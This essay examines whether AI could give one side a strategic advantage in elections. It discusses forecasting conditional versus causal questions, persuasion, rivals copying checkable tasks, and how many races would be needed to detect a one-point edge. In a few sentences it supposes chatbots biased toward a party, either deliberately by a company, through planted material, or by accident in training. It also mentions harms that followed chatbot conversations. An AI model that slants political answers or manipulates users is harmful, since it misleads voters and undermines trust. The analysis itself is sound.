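A campaign needs to know how running a particular ad would change its probability of winning. A forecaster can predict that probability accurately and still be wrong about the ad's effect.

Suppose half of all candidates are behind and win 20% of the time, and the other half are ahead and win 80% of the time. Eight in ten trailing candidates run attack ads, compared with two in ten leading candidates, and the ads have no effect. Candidates who run attack ads will win 32% of the time, and candidates who don't will win 68%. A forecaster could accurately report those two numbers, but a campaign that took them as advice would wrongly conclude that attack ads greatly reduce its chance of winning.

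How often candidates who run an ad win is a conditional question, and whether running the ad helps them win is a causal one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody can observe how the same election would have gone if the campaign had made the other choice.

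The institute's solution is to test AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. This should show whether a system understands the difference between the two kinds of question, but it won't show whether the system understands voters.

AI companies can replay ordinary forecasting questions too. They give a system only the information available on some past date and compare its prediction with what happened. This gives forecasting the fast, repeatable reward that Clogger lacks. But the historical record contains only the campaigns that people ran, so replaying it can't reward a system for recommending a better one.

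### Persuading people against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction concerns persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". This is narrower than persuasion in general, and they criticise earlier research for ignoring the difference. Some tests measured only whether people believed a claim, and others measured whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

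By that standard, the experiments on political persuasion don't refute the prediction. Telling a researcher that one now supports a policy requires no sacrifice, and signing a petition takes a minute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a study in which GPT-4 won most of its debates against people, but losing a debate doesn't harm anyone's interests. The paper also mentions suicides and an attempted assassination that followed conversations with chatbots. The people in those cases did act against their interests, but even if the chatbots contributed, a handful of cases can't show that AI is better than a trained manipulator at getting people to do so.

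Even if the prediction is completely right, a candidate facing a persuasive AI system may still have reason to worry. Voters give up almost nothing by choosing one candidate over another, and a campaign usually argues that voting for its candidate is in their interests.

### Small gains and quick copies

The third premise, that better campaign work wins votes, is true, but ad testing and late voter contact gain very few votes in general elections. The premise is stronger for primaries, ballot measures and judicial races, so if AI does decide an election, it is more likely to be one of these than a presidential contest.

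The fourth premise requires rivals to be slow, but a recent example from forecasting shows how fast they can be. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the AI system that won the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times reports that it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One tournament involves a lot of luck, but the system was also leading a separate competition for AI systems.

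This suggests that the argument's premises work against each other. When a task is easy to check, a rival can use the same checks to learn what works and catch up. A secret method for writing fundraising emails soon loses its value if anyone with a mailing list can test a thousand alternatives. Skills that are hard to check, such as judging which issue will matter in October, are harder to copy, but the first premise gives no reason to expect AI to be especially good at them.

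A side can still keep a lead in work whose results can be checked if its rival refuses to use AI, has much less data or runs out of time. These are limitations of the rival, and such limitations can equally preserve advantages that have nothing to do with AI.

### Three places an advantage could appear first

The original argument predicts an advantage in whole elections. There are at least two alternatives.

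| Where AI gives an advantage first | What people would observe | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole elections | The side with better AI repeatedly wins more close races than forecasts imply, against opponents with similar money | None that separates AI from other causes |
| Checkable campaign tasks | Cheaper ads, more donations and sign-ups, and better contact lists, with little change in who wins | Controlled tests for some tasks, and widespread use by consultants |
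| Everyday chatbots | The views of people who use them drift in one direction, whether or not a campaign intended it | Wide reach, but no measured effect on votes |

The second hypothesis has the best support. It follows from the verifier's law and from Barak and Edelman's distinction between short and long tasks. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist quoted by NPR, made a similar point when he said that AI ads were quicker to make and might be cheaper, but weren't necessarily "pivotal in the way that traditional live ads might be."

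The first hypothesis could also hold if somebody found a checkable task that moved many votes. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a supporter could ask an AI assistant to write to everyone in their address book, using years of past correspondence to make each message personal. People are more likely to read a message from a friend than one from a campaign, so this might solve the problem of reaching voters. The campaign could check whether the friends signed up or turned out to vote. But friends who realised that software had written the messages might stop reading them, and the first campaign to try it would have the least annoyed audience.

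The third hypothesis is the most damaging to the original argument, because the influence it describes has no victory condition. Someone who asks a chatbot about inflation isn't taking part in a contest, and nobody records whether the answer changed a vote two years later. AI companies mostly try to keep their chatbots neutral on such questions. Alexander would like chatbots to be able to express views eventually, and suggests using forecasting to decide which views they may express. A chatbot might then tell millions of people which candidate's policies were more likely to raise wages, which is a causal question of the kind that AI systems haven't yet shown they can answer correctly.

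This kind of influence is a strategic advantage only if it helps one side. A company could deliberately bias its chatbot's answers, outsiders could plant material for chatbots to find, or training could accidentally make the answers favour one party. In the last case, AI could be important to the result without being part of anyone's strategy.

### Finding a one-point edge

Even if AI had already given one side a small advantage in elections, researchers would struggle to find it. Imagine an experiment that randomly gives one party's candidate the best available AI system in some races and not in others, then compares how far each lead ends up from its forecast. The number of races needed in each group is

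n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / d²

This is the sample-size formula for campaign tests with σ², the variance of the forecast errors, in place of p(1 − p). If σ is 4 points and the edge d is 1 point, n is about 250 races per group, or about 500 in total, the same as a test of AI-made ads would need. Detecting a two-point edge would take 63 races per group, and a three-point edge 28.

Only about 40 House races are close in a typical election. With 20 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an edge of about 3.5 points or more, which is far more than most campaign techniques achieve. Reaching 500 races would take 13 elections, or about 25 years, and the AI systems used in the first election would be obsolete by the last.

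If better AI forecasts reduced σ from 4 to 3, the experiment would need about 140 races in each group instead of 250. But some of the error can't be removed, and forecasters still disagree about the starting point. On the eve of the 2026 midterms, forecasts of the chance of a Democratic Senate majority ranged from about even at The Economist to 82% at Silver Bulletin (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*).

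An upset in a single race is weak evidence that AI helped the winner. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat although betting markets gave her opponent a 70% chance, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). If AI had given her a one-point advantage that the markets missed, her chance of winning would have been 39% instead of 30%, with σ at 4. Her victory was therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the advantage as without it.

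An election can go as forecast even if AI gave one side an advantage. Morris's model gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, and they won it easily. But the model used polls, and if AI had changed voters' minds in September, the October polls would have included the change. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their guide that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI hasn't materialised. That is convincing evidence against a ten-point effect, which somebody would have noticed, but much weaker evidence against a one-point effect.

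The other two hypotheses are easier to test. A campaign can detect a one-point change in turnout in a single election, and a change in donations from the emails it sends in one afternoon. An AI company could randomly vary its chatbot's answers and survey millions of users, although it might not publish the results. The first proof of an AI advantage will therefore probably concern fundraising emails and voting reminders, even if AI had a larger effect on elections or opinions first.
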